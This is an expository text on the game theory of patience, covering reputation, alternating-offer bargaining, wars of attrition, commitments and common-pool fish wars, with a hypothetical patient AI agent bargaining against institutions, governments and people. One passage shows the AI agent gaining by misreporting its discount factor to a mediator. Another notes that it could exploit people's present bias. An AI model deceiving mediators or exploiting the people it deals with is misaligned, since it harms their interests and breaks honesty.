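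Schmidt showed in 1993 that reputation still works against a long-lived opponent under two conditions. The player building the reputation must be much more patient than its opponent, and the action it commits to must hold the opponent to its minmax payoff, a condition called *conflicting interests*. An opponent already held to its minmax payoff can't be made worse off for giving its best reply, so it resists only if it doubts the commitment. The product game does not meet the second condition, because an honest firm gives the customer 3, more than the 1 the customer can secure anyway.

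A patient player therefore has a firmer guarantee from a reputation for toughness than from one for honesty. If both sides could build reputations for toughness, they could not both succeed, since each would be trying to hold the other to its minmax payoff. Schmidt's result keeps the opponent's discount factor fixed and lets the patient player's approach 1, so it does not establish that an AI agent discounting at 1% is sufficiently more patient than an institution discounting at 4%.

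Reputations also fade if opponents see only noisy evidence. If a product sometimes fails despite high effort, a firm with an excellent reputation can occasionally cut its effort, because customers will blame most failures on bad luck. After enough rounds, however, customers can tell from the failure rate that the firm is not honest. Dalkıran and Yüksel cite a result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that a reputation of this kind cannot be permanent under noisy public monitoring.

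This does not contradict Fudenberg and Levine, whose guarantee also covers noisy monitoring. Their guarantee is about the firm's discounted average payoff from the start of the game, and the reputation may last long enough to earn the firm most of that payoff. Li and Pei point out that the result on permanence does not determine how quickly customers learn the truth. An AI agent could therefore profit from a reputation for many years and still lose it, which would matter to anyone who dealt with it afterwards.

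### Governments with turnover

A patient AI agent would need a short-lived opponent, which in these models means one that gives no weight to the next round. A government officeholder who discounts at 29% a year comes close to this only when rounds are far apart. In a treaty that the parties review every ten years, the officeholder's δ is about 0.055, but in weekly dealings it is about 0.994, which is far too patient to count as short-lived.

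Officeholders may also care about what happens after they leave, for the sake of their party, their country or their own place in history. If an officeholder gives later events half the weight of events during the present tenure, a payment of 1 a year forever is worth

0.5/0.04 + 0.5/0.29,

or about 14.2. A player with a constant discount rate of 7% would value it the same. Such an officeholder is less patient than the institution at 4% but much closer to it than to a player who cares only about today.

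The reputation argument also requires each opponent to know and trust the record of earlier rounds. A civil service can preserve that record, but a new government may dismiss it as its predecessor's work. Suppose every new government serves four years, deals with the AI agent once a year and starts out believing there is a 1% chance that the agent is honest. In the worst case the agent needs six surprises to convince a government but gets only four rounds per term, so it could spend every term trying to prove itself and never benefit.

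The roles could also be reversed, with an AI model that cares only about its own period of service as the short-lived player facing a long-lived state. In some of the applications Li and Pei discuss, the patient player is a government or central bank. A government wants investors to believe it will keep taxes low after they have built their factories, and a central bank wants households to believe it will keep inflation low.

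Turnover can also make trade possible between players with the same discount factor, because a newcomer and someone about to leave value the coming years differently. *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (Kim and Morooka, 2024) studies games in which players serve fixed, overlapping terms. Suppose two agencies share 100 each period, every official serves two periods, and the agencies replace their officials in alternate periods. If each official weights the second period at 0.6 relative to the first, an equal split gives everyone a weighted average of 50. Giving everything to the newer official raises everyone's average to 100/1.6, or 62.5.

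This gain shrinks as the officials become more patient, because they then value the two periods more equally. Kim and Morooka examine which payoffs are possible, but not whether self-interested players would sustain them. An official in the second period receives nothing, and so has little reason to cooperate.

An AI agent that gave a government early gains in return for later concessions would face the same difficulty. In the twenty-year plan, the officials who received the early income would probably have left before repayment began. A successor who discounts at 29% a year would average about 33 by seizing one year's income and then earning 10 a year. To prevent this, the agent would have to leave the successor at least 33 a year, compared with 13.5 for the institution. The agent's own average would then fall to about 55, barely above the 50 it could get from an equal split.

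## Patience as bargaining power

When Andersson's firms take turns proposing how to divide a market, the patient firm gets most of it. This bargaining procedure comes from Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes a counterproposal one period later. They take turns until one accepts, and neither receives anything before then.

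### Alternating offers

In equilibrium, each player offers the smallest share the other will accept. Let x₁ be the share player 1 keeps when it makes the offer, and x₂ the share player 2 keeps when it does. If player 2 rejects an offer, it can get x₂ one period later, which is worth δ₂x₂ now, so player 1 has to offer δ₂x₂. The same reasoning applies when player 2 makes the offer, so

1 − x₁ = δ₂x₂ and 1 − x₂ = δ₁x₁.

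Solving for x₁ gives

x₁ = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

The other player accepts immediately. The threat of delay determines the shares, although no delay takes place.

This derivation assumes that each player always makes the same offer. A short proof, which Rasmusen (2001) traces to Shaked and Sutton, shows that there is no other equilibrium. Let M be the highest share player 1 could get in any equilibrium when it makes the offer. Player 2 never has to offer more than δ₁M, so it can keep at least 1 − δ₁M on its own turn. Player 1 then has to offer at least δ₂(1 − δ₁M), so M is at most 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁M), which rearranges to M ≤ (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). The same argument applied to player 1's lowest possible share shows that it is at least this number, so the highest and lowest shares are equal.

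If the AI agent with a yearly rate of 1% and the institution with a rate of 4% make one offer a year, the AI agent gets 80.4% when it goes first and 79.6% when it goes second. More frequent offers remove even this small difference. For a short period Δ, 1 − e^(−rΔ) is close to rΔ, so player 1's share approaches

r₂/(r₁ + r₂),

which is 0.04/0.05, or 80%. Only the ratio between the rates matters. If both players were ten times as patient, the AI agent would still get 80%.

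At this split, both sides lose the same amount from a short delay. The AI agent loses 1% a year on 80% of the pie, and the institution loses 4% a year on 20%, so each loses 0.8% of the pie per year. If the AI agent had a smaller share, it would lose less than the institution by waiting, and it could hold out for more.

The bargaining outcome changes if each round of delay has a fixed cost instead of reducing the pie's value by a percentage. Rubinstein shows that the first proposer then gets the entire pie if its cost per round is lower than the other player's. Waiting doesn't cost this proposer more as its share grows, so nothing limits its demands. An AI agent that spends a few cents per round could have this kind of advantage over a company that pays lawyers to negotiate, even if the agent were no more patient.

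When offers are frequent, the theory assumes that players reason very far ahead. With one offer a day, the institution loses only about 0.01% of its share by rejecting an offer. It accepts 20% because it foresees that thousands of further rejections would not improve its terms. A player that reasons only a few offers ahead would have little reason to accept such an uneven split.

### Talks that may collapse

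So far, disagreement has only delayed a deal. Suppose the talks may also collapse, leaving both sides with nothing. This risk adds the same amount to both discount rates, which brings their ratio closer to 1. If the yearly risk is 10%, the AI agent's share falls to (0.04 + 0.10)/(0.05 + 0.20), or 56%.

A replacement hazard has a much larger effect because it applies to only one side. If model retirements expose the AI agent to a hazard of 50% a year, and it places no value on anything after it is retired, it discounts at 51% a year and gets about 7% of the surplus.

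| Situation | AI agent's rate | Other side's rate | AI agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | 1% | 4% | 80% |
| Talks collapse at 1% a year | 2% | 5% | 71% |
| Talks collapse at 10% a year | 11% | 14% | 56% |
| Talks collapse at 50% a year | 51% | 54% | 51% |
| AI agent has a replacement hazard of 50% | 51% | 4% | 7% |
| Other side is an officeholder who cares only about the present tenure | 1% | 29% | 97% |
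| The same officeholder, and AI agent has a replacement hazard of 50% | 51% | 29% | 36% |

A shared risk of breakdown favours equal shares because the side with more to gain from a deal also has more to lose if the talks collapse. Rasmusen builds a separate model on this idea, in which each player chooses how tough to be. Toughness wins a larger share but makes breakdown more likely. The player with the larger share has less reason to be tough, so the players split the pie equally.

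### Alternatives to a deal

Players may also be able to make a deal with someone else. Suppose another supplier offers the institution a deal worth 30% of the pie. The institution would reject anything less, so the AI agent offers 30% and keeps 70%. An outside deal worth only 15% would make no difference, because the institution already expects 20% from the talks and would not carry out a threat to leave.

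An alternative affects the split more if the talks may collapse against the players' wishes. Suppose there is a 10% yearly risk of collapse, after which the institution would receive 30% of the pie elsewhere and the AI agent would receive nothing. The institution now loses less from delay. The split at which both would lose equally from a short delay gives the AI agent 44%, down from 56%, so the AI agent gets the smaller share even though it is more patient.

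*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) describes a 1996 experiment by Weg and colleagues in which changes in outside options moved people's demands in the predicted direction, but not to the predicted levels.

The split can also depend on what the players do to each other during the talks. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the players' actions determine their payoffs in each period without a deal, as when two countries set tariffs while they negotiate a trade agreement. This game can have several equilibria, so the players' discount factors alone may not determine the split.

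### When a player's patience is unknown

The formula assumes that each side knows the other's discount rate. Suppose the institution does not know whether the AI agent discounts at 1% or, because it values nothing after retirement, at 51%. The patient type would get 80% if the institution recognised it, and the impatient type about 7%. The impatient type therefore has reason to pretend to be patient by rejecting low offers.

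A patient agent can show that it is patient by waiting longer than an impatient one would. To an agent with a discount rate of 51% a year, 80% of the pie after 4.7 years is worth no more than 7% now, so only a patient agent would hold out that long. The wait reduces the patient agent's payoff by about 5% and the institution's by about 17%. Uncertainty about the agent's patience can therefore produce delay where the original model predicts none, though the length of the delay would depend on the institution's initial beliefs and on how the players make offers.

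Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) point out in *Patience Is Power* that in models of this kind a player gains from being perceived as more patient. An AI agent with a low discount rate might therefore get poor terms if others expect it to be replaced within a year, while an impatient agent might do well if others believe it is patient.

### Holding out for better terms

In Rubinstein's model, the players can propose any division. The two states in Fearon's model instead must agree on one of two deals in a bargaining phase before the enforcement phase begins. The bargaining phase is a *war of attrition*, a contest in which both sides suffer losses until one gives up.

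In the earlier example, each deal gave one state 0.7 a year and the other 0.3, and both lost 0.1 a year while they disagreed. A state that gives way gets 0.3 a year immediately, so holding out leaves it 0.4 a year worse off while the dispute lasts. If the other state gives way first, the state that held out gets an extra 0.4 a year forever, which is worth 0.4/r at discount rate r. Holding out is therefore just worthwhile if the other state's yearly chance of giving way is r.

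In the equilibrium with delay, each state gives way at that rate. More patient states give way less often, so they take longer to agree.

The longer delay does not take a larger share of the patient states' discounted payoffs, because they care less about each year of delay. At either discount rate, each state's payoff averages 0.3 a year, the same as if it had given way at the start. On average, the delay therefore cancels the entire benefit of winning the better deal. The longer delay matters more to people who care about the number of years without an agreement, such as those living under the threat of an arms race.

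Fearon argues that almost every attempt at international cooperation involves both phases, first agreeing on terms and then preventing cheating. Earlier theorists had tended to classify each issue as one problem or the other. States usually have to bargain first, he argues, because there are many ways to write a treaty on trade, arms or pollution and they disagree about which is best. An international organisation that makes future dealings more certain could therefore make a treaty easier to enforce but harder to agree on. He suggests that his theory may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than earlier theories of cooperation did.

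One reply is that states don't have to settle everything at once. They could sign a partial deal, or one that they can renegotiate later. Whether this helps depends on the terms:

| Arrangement in the example | Expected delay at 4% | Expected delay at 1% | Each state's yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent deal | 12.5 years | 50 years | 0.3 |
| Partial deal pays each state 0.2 a year until a final deal | 50 years | 200 years | 0.3 |
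| Deal expires after five years, followed by a new contest | 2.3 years each time | 2.4 years each time | 0.3 |
| States exchange the better terms every five years | 0.9 years | 0.8 years | 0.48 to 0.50 |

The partial deal delays the final one because each state loses less by holding out. If a partial deal gave each state more than 0.3 a year, neither would have a reason to give way, but both would be better off than in the original contest. Renegotiation shortens each contest by reducing what the winner gains, but the states have to repeat the contest every time the deal expires. Taking turns with the better terms works best because the states then fight only over who gets them first. The gain depends on both states keeping to the schedule.

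### Stubborn bargainers

Fearon's states have the same discount rate. If the AI agent and the institution played the same war of attrition, the institution would hold out only if the AI agent gave way at a rate of 4% a year, while the AI agent would hold out as long as the institution gave way at 1% a year. In the equilibrium with delay, the AI agent would therefore be four times as likely to give way first, which is odd because it is the more patient side.

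A model by Abreu and Gul (2000) removes this oddity by adding a small chance that a player is stubborn, meaning it demands a fixed share and never accepts less. An ordinary player can imitate a stubborn one, and the longer it holds out, the more its opponent suspects that it is stubborn.

Suppose the AI agent and the institution each demand 60% of a pie, and each has a 1% chance of being stubborn. The side that gives way gets 40%, which is 20 percentage points less than the side that wins. The institution loses 4% of 40, or 1.6 points, for each year it waits, so it holds out only if the AI agent gives way at a rate of at least 1.6/20, or 8% a year. The AI agent loses only 0.4 points a year, so it needs the institution to give way at a rate of at least 0.4/20, or 2% a year.

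These rates determine how quickly each side gains a reputation for stubbornness. If the AI agent would normally give way at 8% a year and has not done so, it soon looks stubborn, and after about 58 years the institution would be certain that it was. The AI agent would need about 230 years to become equally certain about the institution.

An ordinary institution never holds out against an opponent it knows to be stubborn, so it must have given way by year 58. Giving way at 2% a year is too slow for that, so the equilibrium requires the institution to give way at the start with a probability of about 97%. Patience is again an advantage, and the long contest almost never takes place.

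As the chance of stubbornness becomes very small, the AI agent can win with any demand up to 80%, whatever the institution demands. If the agent demands 90%, the institution can win by demanding half. Abreu and Gul's model therefore gives the same split as Rubinstein's, but through different reasoning.

A strong enough reputation for stubbornness can outweigh patience. In this example, if the AI agent put the chance that the institution was stubborn above about 32%, the agent would be the one to give way at the start. A government might create this belief by pointing to a law or a parliament that would block anything less than its demand.

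### Commitments before bargaining

A player that can bind itself does not have to build a reputation for stubbornness. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, credit Schelling with explaining in 1956 how a bargainer can gain by limiting its own choices. If the institution irrevocably committed to rejecting any share below 50%, the AI agent would do better to accept 50% than to get nothing, however patient it was. But if both sides commit to demands that add up to more than 100%, they cannot reach a deal.

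DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes how such commitments might work between advanced AI agents, which may be able to make credible commitments that people cannot. In the model's first phase, before bargaining starts, each agent can commit to limits on its bargaining procedure, open or close channels through which it learns of the other's commitments, or spend time preparing. The second phase, bargaining, begins once each agent knows the other's procedure. The agents then state their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource accordingly. If they lock in incompatible demands, both do what they said they would, which may mean conflict.

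An agent can also commit to a conditional procedure. For example, it could demand everything if it can prove that the other agent would eventually accept, and otherwise accept no less than half. It then does not have to choose between fixing a rigid demand early and conceding to whoever commits first.

Alice can also benefit from closing the channel through which she would learn of Bob's commitments. If Bob knows she has closed it, he has no reason to make an aggressive commitment to influence her. This is risky because Bob may reason the same way and close his own channel. DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents predict each other correctly or reach an equilibrium, so they may lock in incompatible demands by mistake.

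DiGiovanni's model does not include a discount factor. A patient agent could presumably spend longer preparing and learning before it commits, but its opponent might use that time to commit first, so patience could be an advantage or a disadvantage. The model also leaves out private information and commitments that are not fully credible, both of which would make the outcome harder to predict.

People use commitments less aggressively than theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs divide 12 euros. One player proposed a division, and if the responder rejected it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. When the responder could first commit to a minimum share, a purely self-interested responder should have demanded 10 euros, but most demanded about half or slightly more. When both players could commit at the same time, both tended to choose the even split, and in later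 rounds they almost always reached a deal. Whether AI agents would show the same restraint has yet to be tested.

### Experiments on patience

Laboratory tests of alternating offers have given the theory weak support. In a design by Ochs and Roth (1989), two people divide 100 points over at most three stages. Each stage that passes multiplies the first mover's payoff by 0.6 and the other player's by 0.4.

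Working backwards gives the predicted offer. In the last stage, the first mover can demand all 100 points, so in the middle stage the other player must offer 60 and keeps 40. Those 40 points are worth 16 to that player at the start, so the first mover should open by offering 16. Ochs and Roth found that the first mover had an advantage, but that behaviour did not closely match the predictions and seemed to reflect a concern for fairness. Fu and colleagues describe later laboratory work in which the number of stages had no effect and changing the discount factors had only small and mixed effects.

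Most of these experiments imitated delay by reducing the amount of money, and paid everyone at the end of the session. Kim and colleagues report that Manzini (2001) was the first to delay the payments themselves. She measured people's discount factors and told each proposer their opponent's factor. Opening offers were essentially uncorrelated with this information, and she concluded that people do not consider time preferences when they bargain.

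Kim and colleagues varied payment delays instead of measuring patience. Their 348 students bargained over $50 in a single session, with a 25% chance after each rejection that the game would end and both players would get nothing. In the main treatment, each rejection delayed one player's payment by a week and the other's by a month. The researchers assigned these delays at random and told both players about them, so the two groups differed only in how long each rejection delayed their payment.

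Players with weekly delays opened by demanding 54.1% on average, compared with 52.1% for those with monthly delays. In the last five of the ten games, the averages were 54.7% and 51.5%. The difference is statistically clear but small, and about half of all opening proposals were equal splits. These results are good evidence that patience affects bargaining power, but the effect on shares is far smaller than in the theoretical example, where the split was 80% to 20%.

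The preference for equal splits is one reason the observed difference is only 2 to 3 percentage points, and the 25% risk of the game ending is probably another. If a week's delay reduces a payment's value by 1% and a month's by 4%, Rubinstein's formula without that risk predicts opening demands of 81% for the weekly delay and 20% for the monthly one. With the risk, it predicts about 60% and 55%. The observed difference is therefore about half the predicted 5 points under these assumptions.

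The advantage also seems to depend on immediate payment. When Kim and colleagues postponed everyone's payment by an extra week, the two groups made the same average demand, 53.2%. In a third treatment, both players faced weekly delays but only one had the extra week. That player demanded 53.3%, and the player who could be paid immediately demanded 51.9%. The extra week should make no difference under constant discounting, but a present-biased player who could have the money today is especially reluctant to reject an offer, and opponents appear to have exploited this. An AI agent without present bias might gain in the same way when it bargains with people over immediate payments.

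Kim and colleagues also measured some participants' patience directly. More patient participants tended to demand more, but almost none of the correlations were statistically significant. This agrees with Manzini's result and suggests that players' beliefs about each other's patience matter more than small differences in patience itself.

### Bargaining between people and AI systems

Fu and colleagues had 78 people play Ochs and Roth's three-stage game, either with each other or with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. People who moved first offered 41.7 points on average to other people and 38.2 to the model. First movers received an average of 57.5% of the total payoff when people played each other and 62.4% when a person played the model.

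When GPT-5.4 moved first, it offered 40 points in 253 of 260 games, well above the 16 that theory predicts for players who care only about their own money. This may have been sensible, since people often reject low offers. When the model's earnings affected nobody else, people accepted 86% of its offers below 50, about the same share as when other people made such offers. When its earnings could go to another participant, they accepted almost 98%.

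The model's responses to people's offers are harder to defend. It rejected 41 of them, and in 40 cases its counteroffer would have left it with less than the offer it had turned down. Its average counteroffer gave the person about 58 points and kept 42, which were worth about 17 after the delay. People who rejected the model's offers in the treatment without a beneficiary made the same kind of counteroffer every time. The model may have imitated a human concern for fairness or ignored the points lost to delay, and the results are consistent with both.

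In the experiment, a recent model that had been told the rules did not bargain as Rubinstein's theory prescribes. The experiment does not measure the effect of patience, because the more patient player always moved first and the discount factors never changed.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two older language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with specially programmed Bayesian agents. Groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. The Bayesian agents tracked how the other players might value the chips, ruled out valuations that conflicted with accepted or rejected trades, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain.

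The Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% of the greatest possible total gain. In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% and the better language model 62%. People's proposals looked fair but were often rejected, while language models made generous proposals that other language models usually accepted. The Bayesian agents proposed trades that favoured themselves, and their partners often refused.

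These results are better evidence about bargaining style than about patience, because every game had nine turns and players lost nothing by delaying. People, language models and Bayesian agents each played only against their own kind, so the experiment does not show whether a generous language model would lose out to a tougher opponent.

*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) compared a language model's prices with Rubinstein's formula. Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargained over the price of an item, with the seller making the first offer. If both players have the same discount factor δ and know the item's cost and its value to the buyer, the seller's share of the gain should be 1/(1 + δ).

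When the prompt told both sides to be patient, the seller took about 63% of the gain, which implies a δ of 0.59. When it told both that they were busy and wanted to close quickly, the seller took about 78%, which implies a δ of 0.28. For an item that costs the seller $1,000 and is worth $2,000 to the buyer, these shares correspond to prices of $1,630 and $1,780. The theory predicts a change in this direction, since an impatient buyer gives up more to a seller who moves first.

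The discount factors are less convincing. They apply to each exchange of offers, which takes a language model seconds, so even the "patient" agents would be extraordinarily impatient if the numbers described actual time preferences. The seller may also have gained by opening with a very high price, which can influence later offers even without discounting. The busy agents' prompt told them to settle for slightly worse prices, so they may have been following that instruction instead of weighing what they would lose by waiting.

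Information mattered as much as the instructions about patience. When both agents were busy but only the buyer knew both the cost and the value, the seller's advantage disappeared. Deng and colleagues always made the two sides equally patient, so their experiment did not test whether a patient language model gets better terms from an impatient one. A direct test would give the two sides different discount factors, swap them in half the games, and let each side move first equally often.

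## Sharing a resource with a less patient player

In Rubinstein's bargaining model, neither side receives any of the pie until both agree on how to divide it. Fleets that share a fish stock can each take fish every season without the other's consent, so the less patient fleet takes more every season, and the patient fleet's restraint mostly benefits its rival.

### Solving the fish war

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) solves the fishing game for two countries. If they catch c₁ and c₂ from a stock of x, the stock next season is (x − c₁ − c₂)^α. A country's benefit from a catch of c is ln c, so doubling a small catch adds as much benefit as doubling a large one.

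Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to take a fixed fraction f₂ of the stock every season. The value V₁ that player 1 places on a stock of x then satisfies

V₁(x) = max over c₁ of { ln c₁ + δ₁V₁((x − c₁ − f₂x)^α) }.

To solve this, guess that V₁(x) = A₁ ln x + B₁ for some constants A₁ and B₁. Let y be the stock that both players leave in the water. Since ln(y^α) = α ln y, player 1 chooses c₁ to maximise ln c₁ + αδ₁A₁ ln y. Each extra fish it catches reduces y by one, so at the best catch

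1/c₁ = αδ₁A₁/y.

This makes c₁ and y both proportional to x. The right-hand side of the value equation therefore contains (1 + αδ₁A₁) ln x, while the left-hand side contains A₁ ln x. The two match if A₁ = 1/(1 − αδ₁). Now define

γᵢ = αδᵢ/(1 − αδᵢ),

which has no connection with the training parameter γ. The best catch is then c₁ = y/γ₁, and by the same argument c₂ = y/γ₂. Putting both into y = x − c₁ − c₂ gives y = x/(1 + 1/γ₁ + 1/γ₂), so player i takes the fraction

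(1/γᵢ)/(1 + 1/γ₁ + 1/γ₂).

Suppose α is 0.9, so the stock recovers slowly, and δ is 0.99 for the AI agent and 0.96 for the institution. Then γ is about 8.17 for the AI agent and 6.35 for the institution. The AI agent takes 9.6% of the stock each season and the institution takes 12.3%.

The next table compares this pair with other combinations of players. It gives the long-run stock and catches as percentages of the stock that would exist without fishing.

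| Who fishes | Taken each season | Long-run stock | Long-run catch per season |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent alone | 10.9% | 35% | 3.9% |
| Two AI agents | 9.8% each | 14% | 1.37% each |
| AI agent and institution | 9.6% and 12.3% | 11% | 1.04% and 1.34% |
| Two institutions | 12.0% each | 9% | 1.02% each |

If an AI agent replaces one of two institutions, its patience raises the long-run stock by more than a quarter. The agent's long-run catch is only about 2% higher than that of the institution it replaced, while the remaining institution's catch rises by 31%.

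The AI agent cannot reserve the fish it spares. It leaves more in the water because it values next season's catch more than the institution does, but the institution also fishes from next season's larger stock and again takes the larger share. The agent therefore waits every season without being compensated, whereas in the plans that trade early payoffs for later ones, the patient player eventually receives the later payoffs.

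How much the AI agent loses depends on how fast the stock recovers. If α is 0.5, both players fish heavily because the stock grows back quickly, and the agent gets 49% of the total catch. It gets 44% if α is 0.9, and only 20% if α is 1, when nothing grows back.

### The same game in continuous time

In the differential game, the stock changes at the rate g(x) − h₁ − h₂, and player i's value equation is

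rᵢVᵢ(x) = max over hᵢ of { u(hᵢ) + Vᵢ′(x)[g(x) − h₁ − h₂] },

where u(hᵢ) is the benefit from catching fish at the rate hᵢ. The left-hand side of the value equation is the yearly return that player i requires on the stock's value to it. The right-hand side is what the player gets, namely the benefit of today's catch plus the change in the stock's value as the stock grows or shrinks.

The best catch satisfies u′(hᵢ) = Vᵢ′(x), so each player fishes until one more fish caught is worth as much to it as one more left in the sea. Substituting this rule into the value equations gives two linked differential equations for V₁ and V₂.

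They have a simple solution if u is the logarithm and the stock grows at the rate −ax ln x, where a larger a means faster recovery. Guessing Vᵢ(x) = Aᵢ ln x + Bᵢ again, the rule for the best catch gives hᵢ = x/Aᵢ, and matching the terms in ln x gives Aᵢ = 1/(rᵢ + a). Each player therefore catches

hᵢ = (rᵢ + a)x.

For an oil field, a is 0 and each player extracts at its own discount rate. The AI agent takes 1% of the remaining oil a year and the institution takes 4%, so the AI agent ends up with a fifth of the field. In Rubinstein's model, the AI agent got four fifths with the same two discount rates. Together the players extract half the oil in 14 years, which would have taken the AI agent 69 years alone.

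Most differential games have no such neat solution. *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw, 2026) studies a lake that farms pollute with phosphorus. Mud on the lake bed stores phosphorus and can release it, so a little more pollution may cause a sudden collapse. The value function then has kinks, and the equations can have several solutions, not all of which are equilibria. The paper's method starts with a guess at both the strategy and the value function and improves them together.

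They also distinguish two kinds of equilibrium. In an *open-loop* equilibrium, each player fixes its whole schedule at the start. In a *feedback* equilibrium, which is Markov perfect, each player responds to the current state. They find that the feedback equilibrium can come close to full cooperation when the model tracks the mud as well as the water. All their players are identical, so the result does not show who would gain if the players' patience differed.

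### Players who do not discount at all

Players competing for a resource can use it up quickly even if they care about every future period equally. *Noncooperative Resource Exploitation by Patient Players* (Mitra and Sorger, 2015) studies a resource that does not grow back, such as groundwater. A player who extracts c gets a benefit of c^(1−e)/(1 − e), where e is between 0 and 1. The higher e is, the faster the value of an extra unit falls as c grows.

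A single owner with a δ of 1 has no best plan, because spreading the same stock over twice as many periods always raises the total benefit. But two players with a δ of 1 have an equilibrium in which each takes a fixed fraction of the stock every period, provided that their values of e add up to less than 1. Each has a reason to consume now, even though it does not discount, because the other will take part of whatever it leaves.

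The players consume heavily in this equilibrium. If e is 0.4 for both players, each takes 28% of the remaining stock per period, so together they use more than half of it in the first period. Mitra and Sorger suggest that environmental policy could drop discounting and treat all generations alike. Their result shows that the game still has a solution without discounting, but it doesn't show that the solution would leave much for later generations.

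They also prove that, if two players differ only in their discount factors, the more patient one takes less in every period. They write that "patience is not a virtue" for that player, though it is good for the resource, because raising either player's discount factor slows depletion.

The patient player's disadvantage depends heavily on e. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.96 and an e of 0.4, the players take 31% and 33% of the stock per period, so the patient one ends up with 48% of the resource. With logarithmic benefits, which correspond to an e of 1, the patient player gets only 20%. Players with a low e don't mind uneven consumption much, so they take the resource quickly, and their patience has little effect on how much they take.

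### Patience and the power to retaliate

A patient player might threaten to fish as hard as its rival, but carrying out the threat may hurt the patient player more than giving in would. *Social Dilemmas, Time Preferences and Technology Adoption in a Commons Problem* (Joosten, 2011) models two players who each make one permanent choice between two types of fishing equipment. One type lets the fish stock recover fully, while the other catches more at any given stock level but damages the stock.

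In his numerical example, the catches in the first season and in the long run are roughly these, with the first player's listed first:

| Equipment | First season | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Both harmless | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| First harmless, second harmful | 3.5, 6 | 1.75, 3 |
| Both harmful | 5.5, 5.5 | 0, 0 |

The players' discount factors determine which game they are playing. Very impatient players both choose the harmful equipment and are content with the result. Somewhat more patient players face a prisoner's dilemma. If they are more patient still, one chooses the harmless equipment and the other chooses the harmful equipment. Very patient players both choose the harmless equipment.

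If the two players fall into different ranges of patience, the more patient one always gets its second-worst outcome. In five of the six possible pairings, it chooses the harmless equipment while its rival chooses the harmful equipment. If it retaliated, it would eventually get nothing instead of 1.75, so its concern for the future deters it. The less patient player expects this and takes the payoff of 6.

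In the sixth pairing, both players are too impatient to limit their use, and they use up the stock. Joosten cites discount rates of 25% to 40% a year for Irish Sea fishermen, which would put them in the prisoner's dilemma range. An officeholder who discounts at 29% would also fall in that range.

Joosten asks whether a deal over fishing off Newfoundland is a real case. Canada accepted lower quotas in it than in an earlier agreement that Spain had broken, though patience is not the only possible explanation. His result depends on the players being unable to change their equipment later. If they could, the patient player could retaliate for a few seasons and then return to restraint.

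### A council that votes on the quota

Many governments limit overfishing by setting a total quota each year. Suppose the quota is set by majority vote in a council whose members all care about the fishery's total profit and differ only in patience. The majority is patient in some years and impatient in others.

A patient majority leaves as many fish as it would if it were always in power, because either side would catch any surplus the next season. An impatient majority leaves fewer than it would if it were always in power, because if it lost its majority, the patient side might keep the spared fish in the sea for years to rebuild the stock.

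This effect grows as the other side becomes more patient, because a more patient majority would protect the fish for longer. Giving the patient members an even more patient AI adviser could therefore make the impatient members fish harder when they control the vote. A binding long-term plan removes this incentive. If the plan gives both groups equal weight and their discount factors are 0.99 and 0.96, the council would manage the stock like a single owner with a discount factor of 0.975.

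### Agreements between unequal players

The players in the fish war could also agree to fish less. Breton and Keoula (2014), in *A great fish war model with asymmetric players*, let a group of players with different discount rates choose its catches jointly, giving each member a weight. For two players whose weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, player i takes the fraction

wᵢ/(1 + w₁γ₁ + w₂γ₂)

of the stock. Gråd (2016), in *Misreporting time preferences in the cooperative management of a common fish pool*, uses their formulas and stresses that the impatient player may need the higher weight, because it gains less from a larger future stock.

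In the example with the AI agent and the institution, the weights are also the players' shares of the joint catch. The next table shows how large a permanent increase in fish-war catches each player would find as good as its gain.

| Institution's share of the joint catch | AI agent's gain | Institution's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 4% |
| 53% | 56% | 10% |
| 59% | 35% | 23% |
| 69% | 2% | 44% |

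The institution would do better to return to the fish war if its share fell below about 48%, while the AI agent would accept a share as low as about 31%. The institution takes 56% of the total catch in the fish war, so it has a strong fallback when the players negotiate.

The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives the institution 59%. If the players instead take turns making frequent offers and keep fishing competitively until they agree, the AI agent's patience helps it, but the institution still gets about 53%. Patience lets the AI agent hold out longer, but also weakens its bargaining position by making an agreement more valuable to it and its fallback worse.

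The AI agent therefore has a reason to hide its patience. Suppose a mediator applies the Nash bargaining solution to the discount factors the players report, and the AI agent reports 0.96 instead of 0.99. The mediator then sees two identical players and gives each half of the catch. It also sets a higher total catch because it believes both are impatient. Even so, the AI agent's true gain rises from 35% to 62%, while the institution's falls from 23% to 5%.

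Gråd finds that whether such a lie helps the liar depends on the true discount factors, the growth of the stock and the way the players set the weights. If both players can misreport, both may end up worse off than if they had told the truth. An honest player may be able to get the other to tell the truth by offering it better terms, and often does better this way than by accepting the lie or competing. In Rubinstein's model, a bargainer instead gains by seeming more patient than it is.

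### Why the group changes its mind

A group can be time-inconsistent even if every member discounts at a constant rate. Suppose a joint authority gives equal weight to the AI agent and the institution. The weight it puts on payoffs t years ahead is then

(0.99^t + 0.96^t)/2.

This weight falls by 2.5% between this year and the next. Between years 50 and 51 it falls by only 1.5%, because by then most of the remaining weight belongs to the AI agent. When year 50 arrives, however, the authority again gives both members equal weight, so it discounts the following year by 2.5%. It then wants to catch more than it had planned, although neither member's preferences have changed.

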